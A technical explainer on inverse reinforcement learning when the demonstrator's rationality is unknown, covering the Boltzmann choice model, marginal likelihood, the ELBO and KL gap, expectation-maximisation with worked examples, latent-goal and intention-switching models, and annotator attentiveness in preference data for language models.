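# Inverse reinforcement learning with unknown rationality: expectation-maximisation, variational inference and the gap between the evidence lower bound and the likelihood

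## Inferring rewards when the demonstrator's rationality is unknown

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function, a numerical account of what someone wants, from that person's observed behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Researchers use IRL when people can perform a task more easily than they can specify what good performance is. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A hand-written reward for matching the speed of the traffic leaves out the distance a careful driver keeps from the cars in front and behind, and each omission like this requires more tuning. Recordings of real merges already show how drivers balance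 speed and distance. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of, described in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is in Google Maps. Researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

The demonstrator is the person or agent who supplies the behaviour. Demonstrators make mistakes, so anyone who infers a reward from their behaviour has to assume an error rate. An analyst will mistake errors for preferences if the assumed rate is too low, or preferences for errors if it is too high. Analysts rarely know the rate in advance, and it can differ between demonstrators.

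### States, actions and Q-values

Most IRL methods describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s (for the merging car, the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles) and the demonstrator picks an action a (brake, hold speed, accelerate). The transition probability p(s′|s,a) is the chance that s′ comes next, and the reward function r(s,a) gives the immediate reward. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given step onward. A policy π(a|s) assigns a probability to each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

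What links rewards to choices is the optimal Q-value, Q*(s,a): the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) max Q*(s′,a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a driver can either take a payoff of 5 now, after which nothing more happens, or take nothing now and reach a state whose best action has a Q-value of 10. The two Q-values are 5 and 9. A good planner gives up the 5, and an observer who looked only at immediate payoffs would misread the choice.

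In the usual problem, the analyst knows the states, actions and transitions but not the reward. The reward has a parameter θ, e.g. a list of weights on features such as speed and following distance, and each θ implies its own Q-values. Computing them normally means solving the planning problem again for every candidate θ, which Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) call a notorious obstacle in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Even unlimited data may not identify a single reward, since many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

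### The Boltzmann model

If demonstrators never erred, each action would be one with the highest Q-value, and a single slip in the data would rule out the true reward. The Boltzmann model, also known as the softmax or multinomial logit model, leaves room for slips:

p(a | s, θ, β) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s,a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s. The number β is the demonstrator's rationality. At β = 0 every action has the same probability, whatever its value. As β goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the best action. In between, the log-odds of one action over another equal β times the difference between their Q-values. With a difference of 1, a demonstrator picks the better of two options 73.1% of the time at β = 1 and 98.2% of the time at β = 4. Only differences count: adding the same constant to every Q-value in a state leaves the probabilities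 unchanged.

Psychologists, economists and AI researchers all use this formula, and there is more than one argument for it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it for someone who accepts an average reward within some margin of the best available. Of all the ways of choosing that meet this condition, the Boltzmann model has the maximum entropy, which means it adds the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin gives a lower β.

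Economists derive the same formula without assuming that people make mistakes. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always choose the option they like best, but the observer cannot see all of their tastes. If the unobserved tastes follow an extreme value distribution with scale σ, the choices look to the observer like Boltzmann choices with β = 1/σ. A low β may therefore reflect the observer's ignorance as much as the demonstrator's carelessness. The economists' Q-values also differ slightly because they include the expected benefit of future unobserved tastes. They approach Q* only as σ shrinks to zero, so values of β from the two traditions are not strictly comparable. (In economics, β usually stands for the discount factor.) Rawat and Rust call the distributional assumption restrictive and attribute its popularity largely to the computation it saves.

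### How rationality can vary

Bajgar and colleagues write that most current methods for inferring a distribution over rewards still require the designer to specify β, and they leave estimating it from demonstrations to future work. Using a single β for every person, situation and moment is a strong assumption, and there are several ways to relax it.

The simplest approach is to give each demonstrator a separate β. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as a common way to model differences in annotators' reliability in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. It warns that ignoring such differences can bias the estimated reward. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) uses a related idea for learning from demonstrations. It assumes that all demonstrators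 share the same optimal and suboptimal components of behaviour and differ only in their level of expertise, which is unknown.

One number per person may still be too coarse, because an annotator can be more reliable on some prompts than on others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant with a function β(s), so a person can be close to optimal in familiar states and erratic elsewhere. The proposal is mostly theoretical, and Lerner reports a small check on simulated agents but no results on people. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) instead lets rationality vary by feature. After a robot asks a person to attend to certain features, the model assigns high rationality to those features in the new demonstrations and low rationality to the rest.

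Rationality can also change over time, as people tire or improve with practice. Lerner notes that learning during data collection would break the assumption that a person's runs are independent. Some methods let β differ at every interaction. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) estimates β from each correction a person gives a robot, according to how efficiently the person's effort produced the result. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) sets β for each comparison according to how reliable the answer is expected to be.

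### Why one common β is not enough

A calculation shows what goes wrong when demonstrators differ in β but the model has only one β. Half of a population chooses at random (β = 0) and the other half has β = 4. Everyone faces two types of choice, each between two options. The better option's reward is higher by 1 in the first type and by 2 in the second. Each choice ends the episode, so differences in Q-value equal differences in reward.

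| | Reward difference 1 | Reward difference 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better option chosen, β = 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Better option chosen, β = 4 | 98.2% | 99.97% |
| Better option chosen, whole population | 74.1% | 75.0% |
| Log-odds for the whole population | 1.05 | 1.10 |

Under a Boltzmann model with one β, log-odds are β times the reward difference. Fitting this model to the pooled choices therefore gives reward differences in the ratio 1.04 to 1, instead of the true 2 to 1. Changing β does not help, because it rescales both differences equally. With the population's average, β = 2, the inferred differences are 0.55 and 0.53. More data does not help either, because the frequencies in the table are already the long-run ones. Because half the population chooses at random, the pooled frequency cannot exceed 75%, so a reward difference of 2 looks almost the same as a difference of 20.

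The error would carry over into decisions. Suppose option B is 1 better than A, and C is 2 better than A, and a machine must choose for someone between B for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of C and a 40% chance of A. Relative to A, the gamble is worth 1.2 and B is worth 1, so the gamble is better. Under the inferred rewards, the gamble is worth 0.66 and B is worth 1.05, so the machine wrongly chooses B.

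An analyst who knows the make-up of the population can correct for this. Removing the random half from the exact pooled frequencies leaves 98.2% and 99.97%, whose log-odds are 4 and 8. Dividing by β = 4 gives reward differences of 1 and 2. The second estimate is very sensitive to small errors, however. The exact pooled frequency is 74.98%, and if the analyst had observed 75%, the inferred difference would have been infinite. Keeping track of who made which choice is much safer, because the analyst can soon tell from several choices by one person which half that person belongs to.

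### Averaging over rationality

Rationality is here a latent variable, a quantity that affects the data but that nobody records. Instead of fixing its value the analyst can average over the possibilities. Let τᵢ stand for everything demonstrator i did, step by step, and let p(β) be the distribution of rationality in the population. If each demonstrator keeps one β throughout, the probability of τᵢ given the reward parameter is

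p(τᵢ | θ) = Σᵦ p(β) Πₜ p(aₜ | sₜ, θ, β).

Each term of the sum takes one value of β, multiplies the probabilities of all the demonstrator's actions under that value, and weights the product by how common the value is. When β is continuous an integral replaces the sum:

p(τᵢ | θ) = ∫ p(β) Πₜ p(aₜ | sₜ, θ, β) dβ.

Both formulas omit the transition probabilities, which depend on neither θ nor β. The product of p(τᵢ | θ) over all demonstrators is the marginal likelihood of the data, or the true likelihood. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) gave an early version of it as an integral over the policies a demonstrator might have. In their softmax model, the reward and β determine the policy, so the integral becomes an integral over β. They used a gamma distribution for β (a flexible family on the positive numbers).

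The order of the sum and the product depends on how rationality is assumed to vary. In the two-group population, with a reward difference of 1, the probability that one person chooses the better option twice in a row is 60.7%. If β were drawn again from the population at every choice, the sum would move inside the product and the probability would be 0.741 squared, or 54.9%. The first figure is higher because someone who chose well once is more likely to choose well again. If β drifts over time, the sum must run over whole sequences of values. Two levels and 50 steps give about 10¹⁵ sequences, but a step-by-step recursion can compute the sum efficiently if each value depends only on the one before.

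### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

The distribution p(β) is the prior: it describes what the analyst believes about a demonstrator's rationality before seeing any choices. The posterior is the corresponding belief afterwards, and Bayes' theorem gives it as

p(β | τᵢ, θ) = p(β) Πₜ p(aₜ | sₜ, θ, β) / p(τᵢ | θ).

The denominator is the demonstrator's marginal likelihood. In the two-group population, again with a reward difference of 1, the prior probability of β = 4 is 50%. One good choice raises it to 66.3%, while one bad choice lowers it to 3.5%, because people with β = 4 rarely choose badly. Ten good choices raise it to 99.9%. These figures assume that θ is known. If θ is also unknown, the analyst has to infer rationality and reward together, and a larger β can be mistaken for larger rewards.

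The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution, q, is from another, p:

KL(q‖p) = Σᵦ q(β) ln( q(β) / p(β) ).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to p is the average of log(q/p), weighted by q. It is never negative, is zero only when the distributions are equal, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The order of the arguments matters. The divergence is 0.54 nats from the posterior after one bad choice to the prior, but 1.00 nats from the prior to that posterior. The divergence is infinite if q gives any probability to a value that p rules out.

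*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses KL divergence to set the rationality parameter β for a simulated demonstrator whose whole policy π is available. It chooses the β whose Boltzmann policy has the smallest KL divergence from π. Variational inference replaces a posterior that takes too much computation with a simpler distribution q, and the KL divergence from q to the posterior measures the error this introduces.

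### Estimating a reward and computing a posterior over rewards

The literature often mixes two tasks that share this vocabulary. The first is to estimate the reward parameter θ by maximising the marginal likelihood, with the rationality β treated as latent. This gives a single θ, and the only posterior involved is the one over β. Expectation-maximisation, which alternates between inferring β and re-estimating θ, is a standard algorithm for this task. The second is to compute a posterior over the reward itself, p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) p(D | θ), where D is the whole set of demonstrations. This posterior shows how uncertain the reward remains. Its likelihood term may average over β or treat β as known.

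Two early papers on probabilistic IRL treated the demonstrator's rationality differently. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir made the probability of an action proportional to exp(αQ*), where α is the rationality parameter β, and sampled from the posterior over rewards with a random walk. They acknowledged in a footnote that the probabilities should also be conditional on α, but found it simpler to treat α as a plain parameter. They also absorbed the model's normalising sum into a constant, although for a choice among actions that sum depends on the reward. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis later criticised this form of the posterior as ad hoc, and in their own method sampled the reward and the rationality together.

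*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) instead fits a single set of reward weights by maximum likelihood. Its model gives each whole path a probability proportional to the exponential of the path's total reward. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turn. The path model gives each route a probability of one third, whereas a model that chooses action by action with Q* gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each. The data covered about 13,000 trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On the test trips, the most likely route under the path model matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for the action model. The path model used one set of weights for all 25 drivers and had no separate β for any of them.

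The distinction matters when inference is approximate. When the task is to estimate θ, the approximate distribution q describes β, and an error in q is harmful if it changes the estimate of θ. When the task is to compute a posterior over rewards, q is the result, so an error in its spread makes the reported uncertainty wrong even if its centre is right. Evidence about one task need not apply to the other. For example, Bajgar and colleagues find that their approximate posterior over rewards closely matches samples from the exact one, but in those experiments their method is given the β that generated the demonstrations. The match supports their approximation of the reward posterior, but it doesn't show how well a variational method estimates rewards when β is latent.

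## Expectation-maximisation with rationality as the latent variable

The marginal likelihood is hard to maximise directly because each demonstrator's log-likelihood contains the logarithm of a sum over values of β, which does not split into one term per value. If the analyst knew every demonstrator's β, there would be no sum and the task would be ordinary IRL. Expectation-maximisation (EM), which Dempster, Laird and Rubin set out in general form in 1977, uses this fact by alternating two steps. The E-step holds the reward parameter θ fixed and computes the posterior over each demonstrator's β. The M-step holds those posteriors fixed and re-estimates θ.

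### The log-likelihood as a bound plus a gap

EM rests on an identity that takes three lines to derive. Take one demonstrator with behaviour τ, and write p(τ, β | θ) for the joint probability p(β) Πₜ p(aₜ | sₜ, θ, β). By the definition of conditional probability, every β with a positive posterior satisfies

p(τ | θ) = p(τ, β | θ) / p(β | τ, θ).

Now take logarithms and average both sides over β, using any distribution q(β). The left side does not contain β, so averaging leaves it alone. Adding and subtracting the average of ln q(β) on the right gives

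ln p(τ | θ) = Σᵦ q(β) ln( p(τ, β | θ) / q(β) ) + Σᵦ q(β) ln( q(β) / p(β | τ, θ) ).

The first sum is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), and the second is the KL divergence from q to the posterior. For any q, they add up to the log marginal likelihood, so the gap between the log marginal likelihood and the ELBO is the KL divergence. Because the divergence is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds the log marginal likelihood. With several demonstrators, each has its own q, and the ELBOs and divergences are each summed over demonstrators.

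In the two-group population from the previous section (half at β = 0, half at β = 4), with a reward difference of 1, the log marginal likelihood of one bad choice is −1.351. If q is the prior, the ELBO is −2.356. The gap of 1.005 nats is the KL divergence from the prior to the posterior.

### Why a round of EM cannot lower the likelihood

For a fixed θ, the log marginal likelihood does not depend on q, so the E-step can close the gap completely by setting q equal to the posterior. The bound then touches the log-likelihood at the current estimate, θ_old. The M-step keeps this q and moves to the value θ_new at which the ELBO is highest. Writing ℓ(θ) for the log marginal likelihood, we have

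ℓ(θ_new) ≥ ELBO(q, θ_new) ≥ ELBO(q, θ_old) = ℓ(θ_old).

The first inequality holds because the ELBO is a lower bound everywhere, the second because the M-step maximised it, and the equality because the E-step was exact. The log-likelihood rises by more than the bound does, because q no longer matches the posterior at θ_new and the resulting gap between the bound and the log-likelihood adds to the gain. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, Nguyen, Low and Jaillet rely on the guarantee that EM never lowers the likelihood. They use EM in place of a search over all their parameters at once, which they say would take too much computation.

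With q fixed at the old estimate, the log-likelihood and the bound are equal only at that estimate. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) derives the identity in an appendix but then writes the two as equal for every θ. The error does not affect the algorithm, which still maximises the right quantity.

The ELBO is the average of ln p(τ, β | θ) under q plus the entropy of q. The entropy does not involve θ, so the M-step only has to maximise the average, which is called the expected complete-data log-likelihood. Many papers call it the Q function, but it is unrelated to Q-values. The M-step does not have to reach the maximum, because the chain of inequalities still holds for any θ that raises the average. This matters in IRL, where the M-step is usually a few steps of gradient ascent.

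An inexact E-step is more serious. If q differs from the posterior, the ELBO is already below the log-likelihood at θ_old, so the M-step can raise the ELBO by narrowing that gap while the likelihood falls.

### The algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning

Suppose that rationality takes one of K levels, b₁ to b_K, with prior probabilities p₁ to p_K. The algorithm is then as follows.

1. Choose starting values for θ and, if they are unknown, for the prior probabilities.
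2. Solve the planning problem for the current θ to obtain the Q-values.
3. E-step: for each demonstrator i and level k, compute the posterior probability wᵢₖ = pₖ Πₜ p(aₜ | sₜ, θ, bₖ) / Σⱼ pⱼ Πₜ p(aₜ | sₜ, θ, bⱼ).
4. M-step: find the θ that maximises Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢₖ Σₜ ln p(aₜ | sₜ, θ, bₖ). If the prior is unknown, set each pₖ to the average of wᵢₖ over demonstrators.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the marginal likelihood stops rising.

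Step 4 is a weighted IRL problem. Each demonstration enters K times, once for every rationality level, and each copy counts in proportion to its posterior probability. The gradient shows what the weights do:

Σᵢ Σₖ wᵢₖ bₖ Σₜ [ ∇Q*(sₜ,aₜ) − Σ p(a′ | sₜ, θ, bₖ) ∇Q*(sₜ,a′) ],

where the inner sum runs over actions a′. The factor bₖ means that a copy with β = 0 contributes nothing. A demonstrator whose actions look random under the current reward therefore almost drops out of the next estimate, without the analyst having to decide whom to exclude.

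The latent variable adds little computation. Q* is defined by optimal behaviour after the current action and does not depend on β, so one planning solution works for all K levels and only the softmax changes. A continuous β is hardly more difficult when each person has a single value, because the posterior is then one-dimensional and a grid of a hundred points usually represents it well enough. Exact E-steps become impractical when the latent variable has many dimensions, as when β varies by state or parts of the behaviour are missing.

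The analyst must fix either the levels bₖ or the size of the reward in advance, because a larger β can be mistaken for larger rewards.

### Four people and a thermostat

In an example small enough to compute by hand, four people who share a room set its thermostat one after another, to −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 4 degrees from normal. Everyone wants the same temperature θ, and the reward for a setting a is −(a−θ)²/2. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability density of a is proportional to exp(−β(a−θ)²/2), which is a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1/β. A more careful person has a higher β, so their settings tend to be closer to θ. The prior on β is a gamma distribution with shape 3/2 and rate 3/2, so its mean is 1.

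The E-step is exact because the gamma prior combines neatly with the normal distribution. One observed setting raises the shape by 1/2 and the rate by (a−θ)²/2. The posterior is therefore a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 3/2 + (a−θ)²/2, and its mean is

E[β | a, θ] = 4 / (3 + (a−θ)²).

For the M-step, the part of the log-density that depends on θ is −β(a−θ)²/2. It is linear in β, so only the posterior mean matters, and the best θ is the average of the four settings weighted by the posterior means. (In the softmax model the normalising sum also involves β, and the M-step needs the whole posterior.)

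The ordinary average of the settings is 1.00, which would be the maximum likelihood estimate if all four people had the same β. Starting from there, EM proceeds like this:

| θ | Mean β, setting −0.2 | Mean β, setting 0 | Mean β, setting 0.2 | Mean β, setting 4 | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.33 | −8.522 |
| 0.41 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.31 | 0.25 | −7.711 |
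| 0.26 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.24 | −7.654 |
| 0.23 | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.33 | 0.23 | −7.653 |

The estimate settles at 0.23. At the start, the fourth person looks less careful than the others because 4 is further from 1 than the other settings, so this person's share of the weight drops from a quarter to a tenth. That moves θ towards the other three settings, which makes the fourth person look even less careful, and their share ends below 6%. The first round raises the log-likelihood by 0.812 nats. The bound rises by 0.576 nats, and the rest is the gap that reopens between the bound and the log-likelihood.

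Averaging over β keeps this problem well behaved. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) instead gives each demonstrator a separate β as a parameter, along with a personal bias, which is a deviation from the reward that all demonstrators share. With one thermostat setting per person, fitting a separate β to everyone by maximum likelihood would fail. If θ is exactly 0, the density at the second person's setting grows without limit as that person's β grows, so the likelihood has no maximum. Choices among a finite number of actions cause less trouble because no probability can exceed 1, but a demonstrator who happened to pick the best action every time would still get an infinite β. Putting a prior on β and averaging over it prevents this, but requires choosing the prior.

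### Local maxima and starting points

EM never lowers the likelihood, but it is guaranteed at best to reach a local maximum, which depends on where it starts, and in principle it can stall at a saddle point. With the four settings above, the likelihood has only one maximum. If the fourth setting is changed from 4 to 20, it has two. EM started at θ = 5, the new average, converges to 0.05. Started at θ = 19, it converges to 19.5, where the fourth person is the careful one and the other three are careless. The log-likelihood is −33.3 at 19.5 and −13.9 at 0.05, but nothing in the run from 19 shows that a higher maximum exists.

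The usual remedy is to run EM from several starting points. Bogert, Lin and colleagues, in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, used ten random starts in their simulations and kept the run whose distribution over trajectories had the highest entropy, a criterion that comes from their maximum-entropy model. For a model like the one here, the natural criterion is the marginal likelihood. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, instead chose one good start by clustering the demonstrations by their features and using the clusters as the first guess.

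Theoretical guarantees for EM are rarely better than local. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study EM when the true state of the world is latent and the learner sees only noisy observations. They prove that their version of EM converges to a neighbourhood of the true parameters, but only if it starts near them. They use EM to estimate how the world works and then learn the reward from people's preferences, so an error in the first stage carries over into the reward.

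### Latent goals: clusters of demonstrators

The thermostat data could also be explained by the fourth person being perfectly careful and wanting a warmer room. Most published work on EM in IRL uses this second kind of explanation, treating the demonstrator's goal as the latent variable and rationality as a known constant.

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) gave the standard version in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*. They assume that there are a small number of intentions, each with its own reward weights, and that each trajectory comes from one of them but is unlabelled. The E-step computes the probability that trajectory i came from intention j, which is proportional to the intention's prior probability times the product of the action probabilities under its reward. The M-step runs IRL once per intention on all the trajectories, weighted by those probabilities.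 They keep β at 0.5 throughout. They note that much earlier work on learning from several experts had instead assumed that the experts shared the same reward and differed in reliability.

The first test of the clustering used a five-by-five grid with puddles between the start and the goal. The 12 trajectories came from two simulated experts, one that avoided the puddles and one that ignored them. EM was allowed five clusters. It recovered two distinct policies, with the other three clusters as duplicates, and sorted the clear-cut trajectories correctly. After the first round, a path that either expert might have taken had a 0.3 probability of belonging to the puddle-avoider. The advantage of the E-step is that it allows such intermediate probabilities, whereas a hard assignment would have put the ambiguous path in one group and let it distort that group's reward.

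The second test used a driving simulator, in which one person imitated four styles, from a safe driver to one who hit every car. EM ran for ten rounds with six clusters. The learner then saw a new trajectory from one of the styles, computed the probability of each cluster given that trajectory, and planned with the average of the cluster rewards weighted by those probabilities. This worked much better than treating all the data as coming from one expert, and better than learning from the new trajectory alone. The test also compared seven IRL methods inside the M-step. The two that maximise a likelihood did best, as one would expect, because the argument that the likelihood cannot fall doesn't apply to methods that optimise something else. These results come from a single simulator and a single target style.

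The latent-rationality model is a mixture of goals in which all the reward vectors are proportional, because multiplying all the reward weights by a constant has the same effect on choices as multiplying β by it. If EM with a fixed β finds one cluster with weights of 2 for speed and −4 for collisions, and another with 0.5 and −1, the two groups want the same thing and differ fourfold in rationality. Restricting the reward vectors to be proportional is useful when they really are, because every demonstrator then contributes to one estimate of θ. Otherwise, the model treats a person with unusual wishes as a careless person with ordinary ones, as it does with the fourth thermostat user if that user really does like a warm room.

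### Latent goals that switch during a demonstration

A demonstrator may also change goals partway through. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a driver heading to a food centre by highway who takes another route when an electronic toll comes into effect. Their model has a finite set of reward functions, and the probability of switching between them can depend on the state. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler version, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, in which the goal follows a Markov chain, so the next goal depends only on the current one, with fixed probabilities.

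As with a β that drifts over time, there are far too many sequences of goals to list, and the E-step needs a step-by-step recursion, the forward–backward algorithm. The forward pass computes, for each step t and goal k, the joint probability Fₜ(k) of the actions up to t and of goal k at t:

Fₜ(k) = πₖ(aₜ | sₜ) Σⱼ Fₜ₋₁(j) Λⱼₖ,

where πₖ is the policy under goal k and Λⱼₖ is the probability of switching from j to k. A backward pass computes Bₜ(k), the probability of all later actions given goal k at step t. The posterior probability of goal k at step t is Fₜ(k)Bₜ(k), divided by the sum of that product over the goals. With n steps and K goals the cost is of order nK², which for two goals and 50 steps means about 200 terms per pass. The result is exact. The M-step then updates the switching table from the expected number of switches and solves one IRL problem per goal, in which every single step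 of a trajectory has its own weight.

Zhu and colleagues compared the switching model with dynamic IRL, in which the reward drifts smoothly instead of jumping. In a simulated grid, an agent headed for a destination and sometimes gave up after hitting a barrier. They measured error as the value lost, under the true reward, by following the recovered one. The switching model had errors of 5.58 for the "goal" phase and 6.39 for the "abandon" phase. With the right smoothness setting, dynamic IRL had a lower error in the first phase, 2.97, but learned the second phase poorly. On recordings of mice in a 127-node labyrinth, the switching model predicted held-out behaviour better, both for thirsty mice and for mice with free access to water. For the thirsty group, two intentions, going to the water and returning to the entrance, gave the best trade-off between fit and complexity.

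A third dataset shows how a latent goal can stand in for latent rationality. Mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the rewarded side changed occasionally. With three intentions, the model found one in which the mice repeated successful choices, switched after failures, and chose correctly 86% of the time. In a second, which the authors label "disengaged", the mice also repeated successful choices but chose more or less at random after an error, and were correct 64% of the time. The label suggests a lapse in effort more than a different goal. Because β is fixed in this model, it can represent a mouse that has stopped trying only through a reward function with small differences between actions.

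*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM; Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the Markov chain with a small recurrent neural network, which summarises the trajectory so far and outputs a probability for each goal. The network can learn to track, for example, how often an agent has already failed, which a Markov chain cannot do. Given the network's outputs, the goals at different steps are independent. At each step, the E-step therefore only has to multiply the network's probability for each goal by the probability of the observed action under that goal, and normalise. It needs no forward and backward passes, which reduces the computation to order nK, and it is still exact.

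PRISM had the highest test likelihood in a grid where the chance of giving up rose with a hidden count of failures, although the Markov-chain model scored almost as high. On the labyrinth data, cut into 238 trajectories of 500 steps, PRISM's held-out log-likelihood was −0.65, against −0.73 for SWIRL, which stores a short history by enlarging the state space. Two details weaken that comparison. In the experiments with discrete states, the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step, so if the held-out score uses the same input, the network can give more weight to whichever goal fits an action it has already been given. On the labyrinth data, the network's training objective also includes penalties for rapid switching, so the likelihood may fall from one round to the next.

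β is fixed in all three of these models. The same recursions would also work for a person whose concentration varies, if the model had one reward function, several levels of β in place of the goals, and a table of probabilities for moving between the levels.

### Latent reliability in language-model preference data

Rationality, or something close to it, is the latent variable in Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*. Chatbot companies sometimes show a user two responses and ask which is better. These users know what they wanted, but nobody pays them to read carefully. Cai and Li propose drawing the two responses from different models, A and B, of which A is known to be stronger. They give each user an attentiveness η between 0 and 1, and set the probability that the user prefers A to

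1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

where μ is the overall probability that A's response is the better one. At η = 0 the user tosses a coin, like a demonstrator with β = 0. Above that, η and β behave differently. A low η pulls every answer towards a coin toss by the same proportion, however obvious the comparison, whereas a Boltzmann chooser with a low β still gets the obvious ones right.

The E-step computes the posterior over each user's η, and the M-step updates the distribution of η in the population. If μ is unknown, the data cannot separate it from η. For example, a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and a user with η = 0.2 and μ = 1 both choose A 60% of the time. Cai and Li therefore assume a known μ that is the same for all users, and suggest estimating it from a few tens of expert judgements. Under this assumption and some regularity conditions, they prove that EM converges to the true parameters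 as the numbers of users and answers grow, because in the limit the log-likelihood has only one stationary point. This is much stronger than the usual guarantee of a local maximum, but it depends on the problem having very few unknowns, and in particular on the M-step not having to estimate a reward.

The authors brought in the reward later, when they discarded the least attentive users and fine-tuned a language model on the remaining comparisons. They simulated 400 users with 50 answers each, using a reward model to simulate the attentive user, and kept the most attentive 80%. On prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, filtering raised the fine-tuned model's win rate against the original from 63% to 67% when users came in two types, and from 58% to 64% when attentiveness varied continuously. On a second dataset, the gains were six points and one point, respectively.

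The benefit of filtering depended heavily on how different A and B were. With μ at 0.98 or 0.74, filtering brought the win rate to 64%, compared with 67% for a filter that knew each user's true attentiveness. When both responses came from the same model, μ was 0.5 and every user chose A half the time whatever their attentiveness, so filtering left the win rate at 59%. All the users were simulated under the paper's assumptions, so these figures show that the inference works when the model of behaviour is right. Real users could depart from that model, for example by reading short answers carefully and skimming long ones, which the paper mentions as a reason to let attentiveness vary with the prompt.

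Discarding users is also cruder than an M-step. Full EM would keep every user and weight each answer by the posterior over that user's attentiveness, so answers from a user who was probably careless would still have a small effect on the estimate.

### When the E-step needs samples

Sometimes the posterior is well defined but too large to compute. The main examples in IRL involve missing data, where the latent variable is part of the behaviour itself rather than a goal or a rationality level.

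Bogert, Lin and colleagues began with cases small enough for an exact calculation. A robot arm had to learn from motion-capture and video recordings how a person sorted 24 balls into two bins. Some balls were soft clay, and the recordings showed how long each movement took but not how firmly the person gripped. Movements with a gentle grip tend to be slower, so the E-step could infer the grip from the timing. After four rounds of EM, the robot sorted 23 balls correctly and damaged none, the same result as a control that was given the grip. A method that ignored the missing information damaged 11 balls, and another earlier method damaged five. Each method learned from a single demonstration by one person.

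The number of terms in the sum over missing pieces of a trajectory grows exponentially with the length of those pieces. Bogert and Doshi, in *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion*, address this problem for a robot that watches two others patrol a corridor, sees only part of their route, and must then slip past them. Forward and backward passes would keep the computation proportional to the length of the hidden stretch, but it would still grow exponentially with the number of patrollers. Bogert and Doshi instead use Gibbs sampling, which fills in the hidden states and actions at random, then goes through them one by one and redraws each from its distribution given the current values of its neighbours. After enough sweeps, the completed trajectories are approximately draws from the posterior, and averages over them replace the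 exact sums of the E-step.

Redrawing several variables as a block can make the sampler explore faster, but each draw takes longer. In simulations with 230 runs per setting and a limit of 25 minutes, the best choice was a small block containing one patroller's state and action at one time step. This gave the most accurate model of the patrollers' behaviour when little of the route was visible. Runs with blocks that covered both patrollers, or three time steps, often exceeded the limit. In trials on physical robots, with ten runs per setting, success rates were close to those in simulation after 45 and 180 seconds of observation, and higher after 360 seconds.

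In Kwon and colleagues' work, the missing data are what an animal perceived. The task is to steer through a virtual landscape to a "firefly" that has blinked once and vanished, with only the motion of the ground as a guide. The experimenter knows the true positions but not the animal's noisy impressions of them. An animal that acts sensibly on a wrong belief looks irrational to an observer who credits it with the right one, so some of what a model with a latent β would record as carelessness appears here as missing information. The latent variables are a whole sequence of continuous observations and beliefs, and no exact sum is available. The authors use Monte Carlo EM. They draw L sequences z₁ to z_L from the posterior under the current parameters and choose the new parameters as

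θ_new = argmax (1/L) Σₗ ln p(τ, zₗ | θ).

They drew 50 samples per round and fitted 500 trajectories from a simulated agent, each with about 5 to 15 time points. The recovered parameters for the agent's reward and its internal model of the task closely matched the true ones. The test involved no real animals, and the fitted model was from the same family as the simulated agent.

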